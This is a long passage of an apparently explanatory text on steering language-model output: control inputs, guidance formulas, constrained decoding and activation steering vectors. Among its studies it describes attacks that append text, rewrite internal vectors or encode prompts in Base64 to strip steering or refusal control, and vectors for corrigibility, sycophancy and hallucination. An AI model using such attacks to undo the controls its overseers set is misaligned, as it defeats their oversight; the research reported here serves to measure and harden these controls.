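An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the style of everything that follows. If the user supplies the source, the model doesn't have to infer it, so only the first factor of the term for that source remains.

Castillo and colleagues trained MANCELLE-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to take 844 properties of text as input. They derived these properties from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each stretch of about 256 training tokens came with a list of some properties it had and some it lacked. One part of the model processes this list, and the part that generates text can use it but cannot change it. They also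 spliced documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and forced the model to rely on the list. If the user sets no properties, the model predicts those of the next stretch itself.

The researchers tested how firmly the settings held by letting automatic attackers add text to each request to remove the chosen concept from the answer. One attacker was the prompt optimiser GEPA, and the other was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison models in the table are versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, which the researchers fine-tuned to follow steering signals in the prompt.

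| Model and type of control | Concept score left after GEPA's attack | Concepts that the trained attacker removed |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, settings computed from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| MANCELLE-3B, settings computed from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow written instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on SteerLM-style lists of levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

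Under GEPA's attack, two stronger open models steered by plain prompting, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, kept only 26% and 19% of the concept score. Without an attacker, prompting these models worked about as well as setting MANCELLE-3B's inputs, and their answers were better overall. The Pythia version trained on written instructions also steered more strongly than MANCELLE-3B. The advantage of a separate input is therefore its resistance to contrary text. However, an attacker who could write directly into the model's internal vectors removed most of the steering.

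The judge scored whether a concept was present, whether the text was fluent and whether the answer followed the instruction. These scores don't measure whether a setting changes a property by the right amount or leaves the other properties unchanged. The approach also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues repeated 54 billion tokens almost ten times, partly to reduce the amount of labelling, and estimate that labelling fresh text throughout would take about half as much computation as the training itself.

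*Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) feeds a control signal into some of the network's layers. The model produced the requested sentiment in 98% of cases for positive text and 88% for negative text, but a property with two values is much easier to control than one that varies along a scale.

### Drawings and sliders for images

For image generators, the extra input can be another image. ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, accepts outlines, a depth map or a stick figure in the desired pose. It freezes the original diffusion model, makes a trainable copy of the part that encodes the picture, and feeds the extra image into the copy. The copy's output enters the frozen model through connections whose weights start at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model, as it does with a low-rank adapter. A sketch of four cars specifies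 their number and position directly, whereas the prompts in Cheng and colleagues' tests had to describe these in words. But somebody has to draw the sketch, and it conveys little about properties such as mood.

Concept Sliders, published by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues the same year, control properties that vary by degree, such as a person's apparent age. The developer trains a low-rank adapter to reproduce the difference between the model's noise estimates for two opposite prompts, such as "old person" and "young person". The user then multiplies the adapter by a number to set the degree. If the model tends to draw old people as men, the slider would also change gender. To avoid this, the developer can repeat the prompt pair with "man" and with "woman" and train the adapter on what the differences have in common. Like balancing the fifty polite answers by length, this addresses only the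 side effects that the developer thought of.

### Deriving classifier-free guidance

A model trained with a condition may still follow it too weakly. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for image generators, turns the strength of the condition into a number. It starts from Bayes' rule for an image x and a condition c:

$$\log p(c\mid x)=\log p(x\mid c)-\log p(x)+\log p(c)$$

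The gradient of log p(x) with respect to x is the score, the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable. A diffusion model's noise estimate is an estimate of this score, apart from a negative factor. Taking gradients on both sides removes log p(c), which doesn't depend on x:

$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The left side is the direction in which a classifier would become more confident that the image fits the condition. The right side needs no classifier, only the conditional and unconditional scores. Multiplying this direction by a strength w and adding it to the unconditional score gives

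$$\text{guided score}=\text{unconditional}+w\,(\text{conditional}-\text{unconditional})$$

At w = 0 the condition has no effect, at w = 1 the model runs as an ordinary conditional model, and above 1 the condition's effect is exaggerated. (Ho and Salimans set w = 0 at the conditional model, so their values are one lower.) One network supplies both the conditional and unconditional scores. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the condition with a blank in 10% or 20% of cases, and 50% gave worse results. The derivation holds exactly only for perfect scores. They point out that the difference between two learned estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

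*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to the logits of language models. Most language models need no special training for this because they can run without the prompt.

Suppose the next word must be "purchase" or "buy". Without an instruction the model has no preference, and with the instruction "be formal" the logit of "purchase" is 1 higher. The guided gap is then 0 + w(1 − 0) = w, and the probability of "purchase" is

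$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

This is 50% at w = 0, 73% at w = 1 and 95% at w = 3. Guidance can also reverse a preference. If "buy" leads by 2 without the instruction and by 1 with it, "purchase" has a probability of 27% at w = 1. At w = 3, "purchase" leads by −2 + 3 × 1 = 1, so its probability rises to 73%.

### What strong guidance costs

Variety falls as the guidance strength w rises. In a text with ten independent choices like the first one, the model picks the formal word all ten times in 4% of texts at w = 1 and in 62% at w = 3. Ho and Salimans measured the same trade-off on small pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, using the Inception score and the Fréchet distance, two standard measures. The Inception score is high when a classifier confidently recognises each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and rises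 when the generated pictures look wrong or become less varied.

| Strength w | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 3.0 | 21.03 | 225.5 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improved the scores for both recognisability and resemblance to the real collection. More guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but less like the real collection, and strongly guided ones had saturated colours. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) explains that guidance removes outliers but also gathers the samples in the centre of the distribution.

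For text, modest guidance strengths can help even with ordinary tasks. At w = 1.5, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, rose from 73.6% to 81.3% at predicting the last word of a passage. When models wrote out their reasoning on arithmetic problems, low strengths raised accuracy, but high strengths lowered it even though more answers had the right format. Guidance nearly doubles the computation because the model runs both with and without the prompt.

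High strengths can also make odd words much more likely. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of an odd word from 0.01% to 0.1%, while the natural word stays at 30%. At w = 1, the natural word is 300 times as likely as the odd one. At w = 3, the formula multiplies the odd word's original probability by 10³, to 10% before rescaling, so the natural word is only three times as likely. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a threshold that excludes any token that is very unlikely under the prompt itself.

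The formula cannot separate the requested property from properties that tend to occur with it. If requesting "harder to read" text makes formal words more likely, a higher w makes the text more formal as well as harder to read.

### Sliders for phrases in a prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, apply guidance to single phrases. Their interface finds expressions such as "funny" in a prompt and turns them into sliders. For each phrase a, the model computes how much the phrase changes the log-probability of every possible next token, and the slider value λ multiplies that change:

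$$\log p_\lambda(x_t)=\log p(x_t\mid\text{prompt without sliders})+\sum_a\lambda_a F_a(x_t)$$

where F_a(x_t) is the log-probability of the token with the phrase minus its log-probability without it. The interface turns a request for three paragraphs into a number box, which only rewrites the prompt, because "three" is not a matter of degree.

To test calibration, Zhang and colleagues requested seven levels of various attributes and had GPT-5-mini rate the results from 1 to 7. With perfect control, each step up in the requested level would raise the rating by 1. The rating rose by 0.61 on average with guidance and by 0.32 with prompts such as "formality: 2/7". GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The test covered strengths from −10 to 10, but the finished slider runs from 0 to 3, so 0.61 isn't a direct measure of the control a slider user gets. They chose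 the slider's upper limit because the effect levelled off at about 3.33. Seven evenly spaced settings from −10 to 10 are 3.33 apart, so this was probably the first positive strength they tried, and the effect may level off at a lower strength.

Twelve people then used the slider interface and an ordinary chat window to recreate target texts, each with four specified preferences. They met an average of 3.61 preferences with the sliders and 3.31 with the chat. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both conditions used Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions less well than leading models.

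### Guidance from a second model

Bayes' rule also allows a separate classifier to steer a language model that knows nothing about the property. For a property a, it gives

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

The first factor comes from the language model. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the property, given the text up to and including the candidate token. FUDGE, a method that Kevin Yang and Dan Klein published in 2021, trains a classifier to estimate this second probability. Suppose the language model gives "buy" 80% and "purchase" 20%, and the classifier expects a formal text in 30% of cases after "buy" and 90% after "purchase". The products are 0.24 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum raises the probability of "purchase" from 20% to 43%. With a perfect classifier, this procedure would generate only formal texts, in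 the same relative proportions as the language model does. Real classifiers have to judge a text from its first few words, and their errors affect the choice of every token.

DExperts, also from 2021, replaces the classifier with two small language models, an expert trained on text with the property and an anti-expert trained on text without it. As An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, describe it, the method promotes tokens that the expert favours and suppresses those that the anti-expert favours. In terms of logits z:

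$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}}-z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, except that the difference comes from two specially trained models instead of one model run with and without a prompt. The related method GeDi uses a single extra model, run with a desired and an undesired control code.

The published results for such methods are a poor guide to how well they work elsewhere. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers. Five were lower and three were higher, with no statistically significant correlation between the old and new scores. The largest drop was for DExperts, which produced the requested sentiment in 50.5% of texts, compared with 95.4% in the original paper. Since sentiment had two values, a method with no effect would score about the same. This suggests that the control had no effect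 in the retest, rather than a weaker one, and the cause could lie in the method or in how the retest ran it. GeDi did well, but it scored 81.0% with one classifier and 97.6% with another.

Setting two properties at once was much harder than setting one. The best method, a fine-tuned model called Prior CTG, produced both the requested sentiment and the requested topic in 53.9% of texts. It got the sentiment right in 85.5% and the topic right in 64.9%. The product of these rates is 55.5%, so the two kinds of failure were nearly independent. When Prior CTG controlled only one property, it succeeded in 92.4% of cases for sentiment and 82.7% for topic. Adding a second property therefore lowered the success rate for each, in addition to requiring both to be right.

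### Steering with word counts

SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, does not use a second model. It counts how often each token occurs in texts with and without the target property, and uses these counts to score how strongly each token is associated with the property. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of choosing one of those 50 by about 4.5, so a combined probability of 50% would rise to 82%.

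In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced learners of English. GPT-4o recognised the intended level in 84.5% of SWAI's texts, compared with 37.1% for prompting, 39.0% for GeDi and 35.1% for DExperts. Three human raters recognised it in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts. Shuffling the token scores lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points, which shows that the steering came from the word statistics and not simply from adding scores. Steering again worked best at an intermediate strength. Adding 1.0 gave an accuracy of only 64.7%, while adding 2.0 or more made the text less coherent and the level harder to recognise.

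The gap to prompting is weak evidence about current assistants, because An and colleagues used versions of Llama that weren't trained to follow instructions. With three levels, 37.1% is close to guessing, and a model that ignores instructions will fail with any prompt. SWAI would also struggle with the request for harder prose that is no more formal. Advanced articles probably contain more formal words as well as more difficult ones, and the table of scores doesn't separate the two. A developer would need two collections of articles that differ in difficulty but match in formality.

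### Rules that a decoder can enforce

A program can check some properties exactly, such as whether a text is valid JSON (a common format for structured data), contains a certain keyword or stays under a word limit. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces such rules while the model writes. A parser tracks the text so far and identifies which tokens could still lead to a valid result. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. If the model finishes the text before reaching the length limit, the text is guaranteed to obey the grammar.

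OpenAI introduced its structured outputs feature in August 2024 and reported the effects of training and constrained decoding separately. Training a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated formats brought its score on the company's own test to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%.

Lorandi and Belz found a similar divide with keywords. C-BART, which builds a sentence around the required words, included all of them in 100% of texts. BOLT, which only makes the words more likely, included them all in 27% of texts, and a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so in about 28%. But C-BART's sentences scored lower for fluency than Llama's, because requiring certain words does not make the rest of the sentence natural.

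No formal grammar defines tone, so a decoder can't enforce it directly. It could ban semicolons, which would close one loophole in the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula, or reject every rewrite whose Heylighen-Dewaele formality score differs from the original's. The second rule would guarantee matching scores, but a score can only estimate whether readers find the two texts equally formal. Any method for guaranteeing a tone depends on a scorer and is limited by that scorer's accuracy.

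### Correcting the distortion with sequential Monte Carlo

Masking tokens one at a time guarantees a valid result but distorts the relative probabilities of the valid results. Suppose a rule allows only the answers "Not formal" and "Very formal". Without masking, the model begins with "Not" 90% of the time, but the next word is nearly always "sure" and is "formal" only 1% of the time. It begins with "Very" 10% of the time, and "formal" follows in 90% of those cases. The model would therefore produce "Not formal" with a probability of 0.9% and "Very formal" with 9%, so "Very formal" should make up 91% of the allowed answers. Masking permits "Not" as a first word because an allowed answer starts with it, and "formal" is then the only permitted continuation. As a result, the decoder returns "Not formal" 90% of the time instead of 9%.

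Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this by writing many drafts in parallel:

1. It starts a number of drafts, each with a weight of 1.
2. It extends every draft by one token, drawn from the masked probabilities.
3. It multiplies each draft's weight by the share of the model's original probability that fell on allowed tokens.
4. When the weights become very uneven, it draws a new set of drafts in proportion to them, so that promising drafts multiply and poor ones disappear. The new drafts all start again with equal weights.
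5. At the end, it picks one draft in proportion to its weight.

With 1,000 drafts in the example, about 900 begin with "Not" and end with a weight of 0.01 each, for a total of 9. About 100 begin with "Very" and end with a weight of 0.9 each, for a total of 90. "Very formal" is therefore selected 91% of the time, which is the correct rate. The correction works only with enough drafts. With ten, there is a 35% chance that none begins with "Very", in which case weighting cannot recover the better answer.

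The weights can also include a score for tone, so one procedure can combine a strict rule with an estimated property. FUDGE relies on its classifier's prediction from unfinished text, but here the final weight can depend on the score of the complete text. Early predictions only affect which drafts are kept, and with enough drafts, errors in them waste computation but don't bias the result. In 2025 João Loula and colleagues applied this approach to Python code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design, and small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. A program can at least partly check the outputs of all four tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about controlling style.

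### Settings that providers offer

Commercial providers offer some controls as settings, and OpenAI has published how one of them works. In gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the reasoning effort, according to the model card. OpenAI trained the models to respond to three levels, and higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. In effect, the line is a control code that the models learned late in training instead of from the start.

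Anthropic's documentation describes its effort setting as a signal that influences behaviour, not a strict limit on tokens. The setting affects the whole response, including the answer's text and tool use, so a user who lowers it to reduce reasoning may also get a shorter answer.

GPT-5 came with a separate verbosity setting of low, medium or high. OpenAI's developer guide gives an example in which the same prompt produced 560, 849 and 1,288 tokens at the three levels. One example shows the direction of the effect but not how much lengths vary across prompts. The setting shifts the default length but doesn't guarantee a particular one. According to OpenAI, explicit instructions take precedence, so a request for five paragraphs should produce five at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

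Personality settings offer even looser control. In November 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT presets such as Professional, Candid and Quirky, each of which changes several properties together, much as CTRL's codes did. A month later it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists, each of which can be set to more, less or default. OpenAI's announcements described the intended styles but not how the settings act on the model or how much each one changes the output.

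## Steering vectors: adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the vectors from which a model computes its next-token scores, whereas guided decoding adjusts the scores themselves. In the most common form of steering, an engineer finds a residual-stream direction associated with a property and adds it to the activations while the model generates text.

### How to make a steering vector

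The usual recipe takes the difference between two averages:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the property and as little else as possible, such as the same paragraph in easy and in difficult prose.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation h at one layer and one token position, often the last token.
3. Average the activations of the texts with the property (h⁺) and of those without it (h⁻), and subtract the second average from the first.
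4. While the model writes, add the resulting vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at the chosen layer.
5. Try several layers, token positions and strengths on separate examples, and keep the combination that changes the property most without spoiling the text.

In symbols, for N pairs:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, such as the subject, and leaves in v any difference that is consistent across the pairs. If the difficult paragraphs are also more formal, v will include both difficulty and formality, much as training a model on fifty short, polite answers makes its output both shorter and more polite.

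*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version, activation addition. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the difference between their activations at selected positions of the user's prompt. When a wedding vector was added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering also lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an early open model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

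Turner and colleagues suggest that steering might produce text that no prompt can. A model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians should assign eloquent mathematics a low probability under any prompt, because its training data contains none. Adding a direction might activate both abilities at once. Difficult but informal prose is a similar, less extreme combination. This is a conjecture that their experiments on topic, sentiment and toxicity don't test.

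A vector from one pair of prompts contains a lot of noise. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B. One letter selects the answer that shows a behaviour, and the other selects the answer that doesn't. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter and later added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect was largest around layer 13. Vectors added after about layer 17 had much less effect, possibly because the network had already used the information.

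In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer, in which the assistant accepts being changed, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) hardly worked. At strength 1 it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

Figures from Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering can noticeably reduce general ability, although their paper concludes that it does little harm. On two-option exam questions, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vector for hallucination, or invented facts, lowered it to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing.

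### A worked example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a side effect arises. Let the activation be h = (0.2, 0.4) and let v = (1, 0.5) be a vector for positive sentiment. At strength 2,

$$h'=(0.2,\,0.4)+2\,(1,\,0.5)=(2.2,\,1.4)$$

Suppose that the later layers read sentiment from the activation with the weights (0.8, −0.2) and formality with the weights (0.1, 0.6). Each reading is the sum of the products:

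| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.48 |
| Formality | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.1 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.06 |

The text becomes more positive, as requested, but also more formal. Lowering the strength doesn't make the change more selective. At strength 1, both readings rise by half as much, so formality still rises by 0.57 for every 1.00 rise in sentiment.

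An engineer who knows the formality weights can remove the side effect by subtracting from v the part that points along them. This leaves the vector (0.89, −0.15). Adding it at strength 2 raises the sentiment reading to 1.57 and leaves formality at 0.26. This can fail in a real model because later layers do more than take weighted sums. When Hahm and colleagues removed the shared part of two linked behaviours in this way, steering towards one still often produced the other.

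### The assumption of straight directions

Steering with a vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a property as a direction and its amount as the distance along that direction. If this holds, one vector should work for every input, and a higher strength should produce more of the property. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also requires that adding the direction produce the behaviour and that removing the activation's component along it suppress the behaviour.

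Some properties vary along a curve in activation space rather than a straight line. Suppose formality follows a quarter circle from (1, 0) for very informal text to (0, 1) for very formal text. Moving halfway along the straight line between them gives (0.5, 0.5), but the activation for moderately formal text is (0.71, 0.71). The later layers then receive a vector unlike those produced in training and may not produce moderately formal text.

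In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, researchers took activations that represented a bell curve centred on 300 and steered them in a straight line towards activations for one centred on 700, aiming to stop at 500. The path between the two was curved, so when the centre reached 500, the model's distribution was much wider than the bell curve they wanted.

It is harder to establish how common such curves are. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, trained networks to compress activations into short codes, then compared the length of the path that follows the data with the straight-line distance. The path was often much longer, which they take as a rejection of the linear hypothesis. But they measured the straight line between the compressed codes, whose scale can differ from that of the activations, so the path could measure longer even in a flat space. Their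 steering results are better evidence. Their method maps activations into a space where certain curves become straight, adds the vector there and maps the result back. In two small models, it generally changed behaviour more than straight steering did.

A vector can also fail because it mixes several properties. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) assumes that many overlapping concepts contribute to the difference between any two activations. If so, a vector estimated from examples includes some concepts besides the target, and these can help or hinder steering depending on the input.

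### Rotation, clamping and variable strength

Adding a vector also lengthens the activation, from 0.45 to 2.61 in the worked example. Transformers rescale activations before most of their computations, so an activation of unusual length can have unpredictable effects. Rotation avoids this by turning the activation towards v while keeping its length. Rotating (0.2, 0.4) all the way to v's direction gives (0.4, 0.2). The sentiment reading rises only from 0.08 to 0.28, and formality falls from 0.26 to 0.16, so rotation also has a side effect on formality, but in the opposite direction to addition.

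*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared adding a vector to activations with rotating them in seven language models. It found that information about concepts lay mainly in an activation's direction, which supports rotation. But keeping the length strictly fixed during strong rotations could make text much less fluent and damage the model's abilities. According to *Selective Steering* (2026), the efficient form of a popular rotation method doesn't preserve length, and in most cases it changes the length even when the requested angle is zero.

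Clamping deals with a different problem. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, a fixed addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already there. Clamping instead moves every activation to the same level along the direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and z̄ is the average level in texts with the property, then

$$h'=h+(\bar z-h\cdot u)\,u$$

With z̄ = 3, tokens at levels 1, 2.9 and 4 change by +2, +0.1 and −1, so all three end at 3. Adding a fixed 2 would put them at 3, 4.9 and 6.

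Other methods vary the steering strength without imposing a single level on every activation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets the target for each token in proportion to how closely its activation already aligns with the direction, so unrelated tokens change little. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) studies steering from one language to another. Activations for each language lie in their own region, where small disturbances grow little, and the method picks a strength for each input that places the activation inside such a region.

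Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 numbers in the activations. They multiply each number instead of adding a constant to it, so the change depends on the input. In one part of Llama 2, steering all 128 numbers raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.52% to 73.70%, and steering a single number raised it to 74.53%. That number was the best of about 32 they tried, so some of its lead is probably luck. Steering some of the others lowered accuracy, which suggests that a full steering vector often combines useful and harmful changes.

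### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs, applying contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the target behaviour. The slope of this difference against strength shows how well steering works. On several data sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, so increasing the strength made the intended answer less likely for those inputs.

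The slope can be negative even when the model's answer stays the same, because a small drop in a large lead also counts. Still, a rate near one half is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

The answer format explained part of the variation, but much remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters A and B at random so that the vector would favour neither. Steering still worked better on some data sets when the intended answer was A and on others when it was B.

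They also extracted vectors under ordinary prompts and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors often still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen-1.5-14B, the larger of the two models. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

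### What predicts failure

An engineer can estimate from the training examples whether a vector is likely to work. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these data sets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, with rates from 3% to 50% depending on the data set. Two measurements predicted which data sets would produce effective vectors.

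The individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ can vary in how closely they agree with their average, which is the steering vector. Two pairs with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) give the vector (1, 0), and so do two pairs with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, measures this agreement. The similarity between each difference and the average is 0.995 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so the vector describes the individual pairs only in the first case.

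The other measurement is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. The two groups formed tight clusters along v for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlapped for the others.

Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. All seven produced vectors that made the intended answer more likely on average, and none was clearly best. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so there is apparently no single correct vector for a behaviour, or at least none that this method finds.

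Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The data fit this explanation, but scattered differences could also come from poor examples or from a data set that groups several behaviours under one name. The experiments used only one old model and multiple-choice questions, so the two measurements still need testing on newer models and longer texts.

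### Steering, prompting and both in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made each vector from 100 pairs of texts and compared it with instructions such as a request for simple language. These are the averages for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters:

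| Control method | Sentiment | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at strength −2 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| Steering at strength −1 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| Prompt for negative or difficult text | −0.30 | 7.19 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Prompt for positive or simple text | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| Steering at strength 1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

At strength 2, steering changed sentiment much more than a prompt did, but the prompt was better at making text harder to read. When steering toward simpler text, doubling the strength made the average summary harder to read again, and readability scores varied far more between summaries. In larger models, prompting and steering had effects of similar size, and prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

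Above strength 2, steering damaged the text in every model. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes reported good news that wasn't in the article, and even stronger steering led to endless repetition. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. The damage was smaller when steering skipped tokens whose activations were already further along the direction than the average positive example, but control was also weaker.

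Combining a prompt with steering gave the strongest control. With a matching prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needed a steering strength of 0.5 to reach a sentiment of about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 without the prompt. The combination could damage text more than steering alone at the same strength, so its advantage comes from reaching the desired level at a lower strength.

The study didn't measure formality, but one of its examples suggests that the summaries had the same problem as the committee paragraph. With steering and a prompt for difficult language, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated a summary in which the United States was "precipitating a global economic calamity, owing to its failure to devise a plan". In the neutral version, the country was five days away from causing a global economic disaster. The new version is harder to read, but it is also more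 formal and leaves out the five-day timeframe.

### A fixed strength under changing conditions

Developers can't choose a new steering strength for every kind of prompt a deployed system receives. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose one strength for each method on separate examples and kept it fixed through three tests. These tested whether the method controlled the behaviour reliably, preserved general ability, and kept working when the prompt changed. They tested contrastive activation addition and ITI, another way to find a direction. They report results of all three tests for refusal in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

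All eight combinations of method and model failed the first test. Contrastive activation addition passed the test of general ability in all four models, and ITI failed it in all four. Only contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B passed the test with changed prompts.

These verdicts are harsher than the underlying numbers. In Gemma-7B, contrastive activation addition failed the first test despite a large effect, raising the share of intended answers from 32% to 54%. The pass on changed prompts, however, is less impressive than it sounds. Ding and colleagues divide the average probability of the intended answer under the worst prompt by its average under the normal one. That probability fell from 0.58 under the normal prompt to 0.48 under the worst in Gemma-7B, and from 0.77 to 0.51 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Gemma passed because its probability started lower and had less room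 to fall.

Scores were lowest when the prompts were written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. All four models fell to around 0.5, about the level of guessing between two answers. Small models may be unable to read such a prompt, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering. Milder changes, such as assigning the model a role, had mixed effects and sometimes strengthened control.

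### Turning instructions into vectors

Steering has done better on some properties that a program can check. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built their pairs from requests with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in valid JSON. They set the steering strength for format rules by clamping. When the prompt didn't mention the format rule, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% in four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

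Writing the rule in the prompt alone achieved 60% to 90% compliance, so the vectors reproduced well under half the effect of the instructions they were derived from. Adding the vector to a written instruction noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

Length was easier to adjust gradually. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, responded to a request for a film plot with 324 words at strength 0, 228 at 5, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. The vector came from general requests to be brief, but at strength 20 it also helped the model stay within prompt limits of one to five sentences.

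To make a vector for banning a word, Stolfo and colleagues compared activations on requests with and without an instruction to avoid it. Adding the vector made the word more likely. The instruction has to mention the word, and the difference between the activations apparently captured the mention more strongly than the ban. Subtracting a vector for including the word solved the problem.

Stolfo and colleagues also steered for two properties at once, such as format and length, by adding the vector for each property at the layer where it worked best. Compliance with both instructions improved. The instructions in each pair didn't conflict, however, and the researchers expect problems with instructions that do.

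### Persona vectors and preventative steering

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure can extract a persona vector from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector from the activations while the model runs weakens the trait. Engineers can also detect a trait growing stronger by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector, without changing them.

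*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors on two open models and found that some traits could be steered, some were already part of the models' normal behaviour, and others resisted steering. Combining two traits caused harmful interference only when each could be steered on its own. The paper concludes that a set of sliders poorly describes how traits respond.

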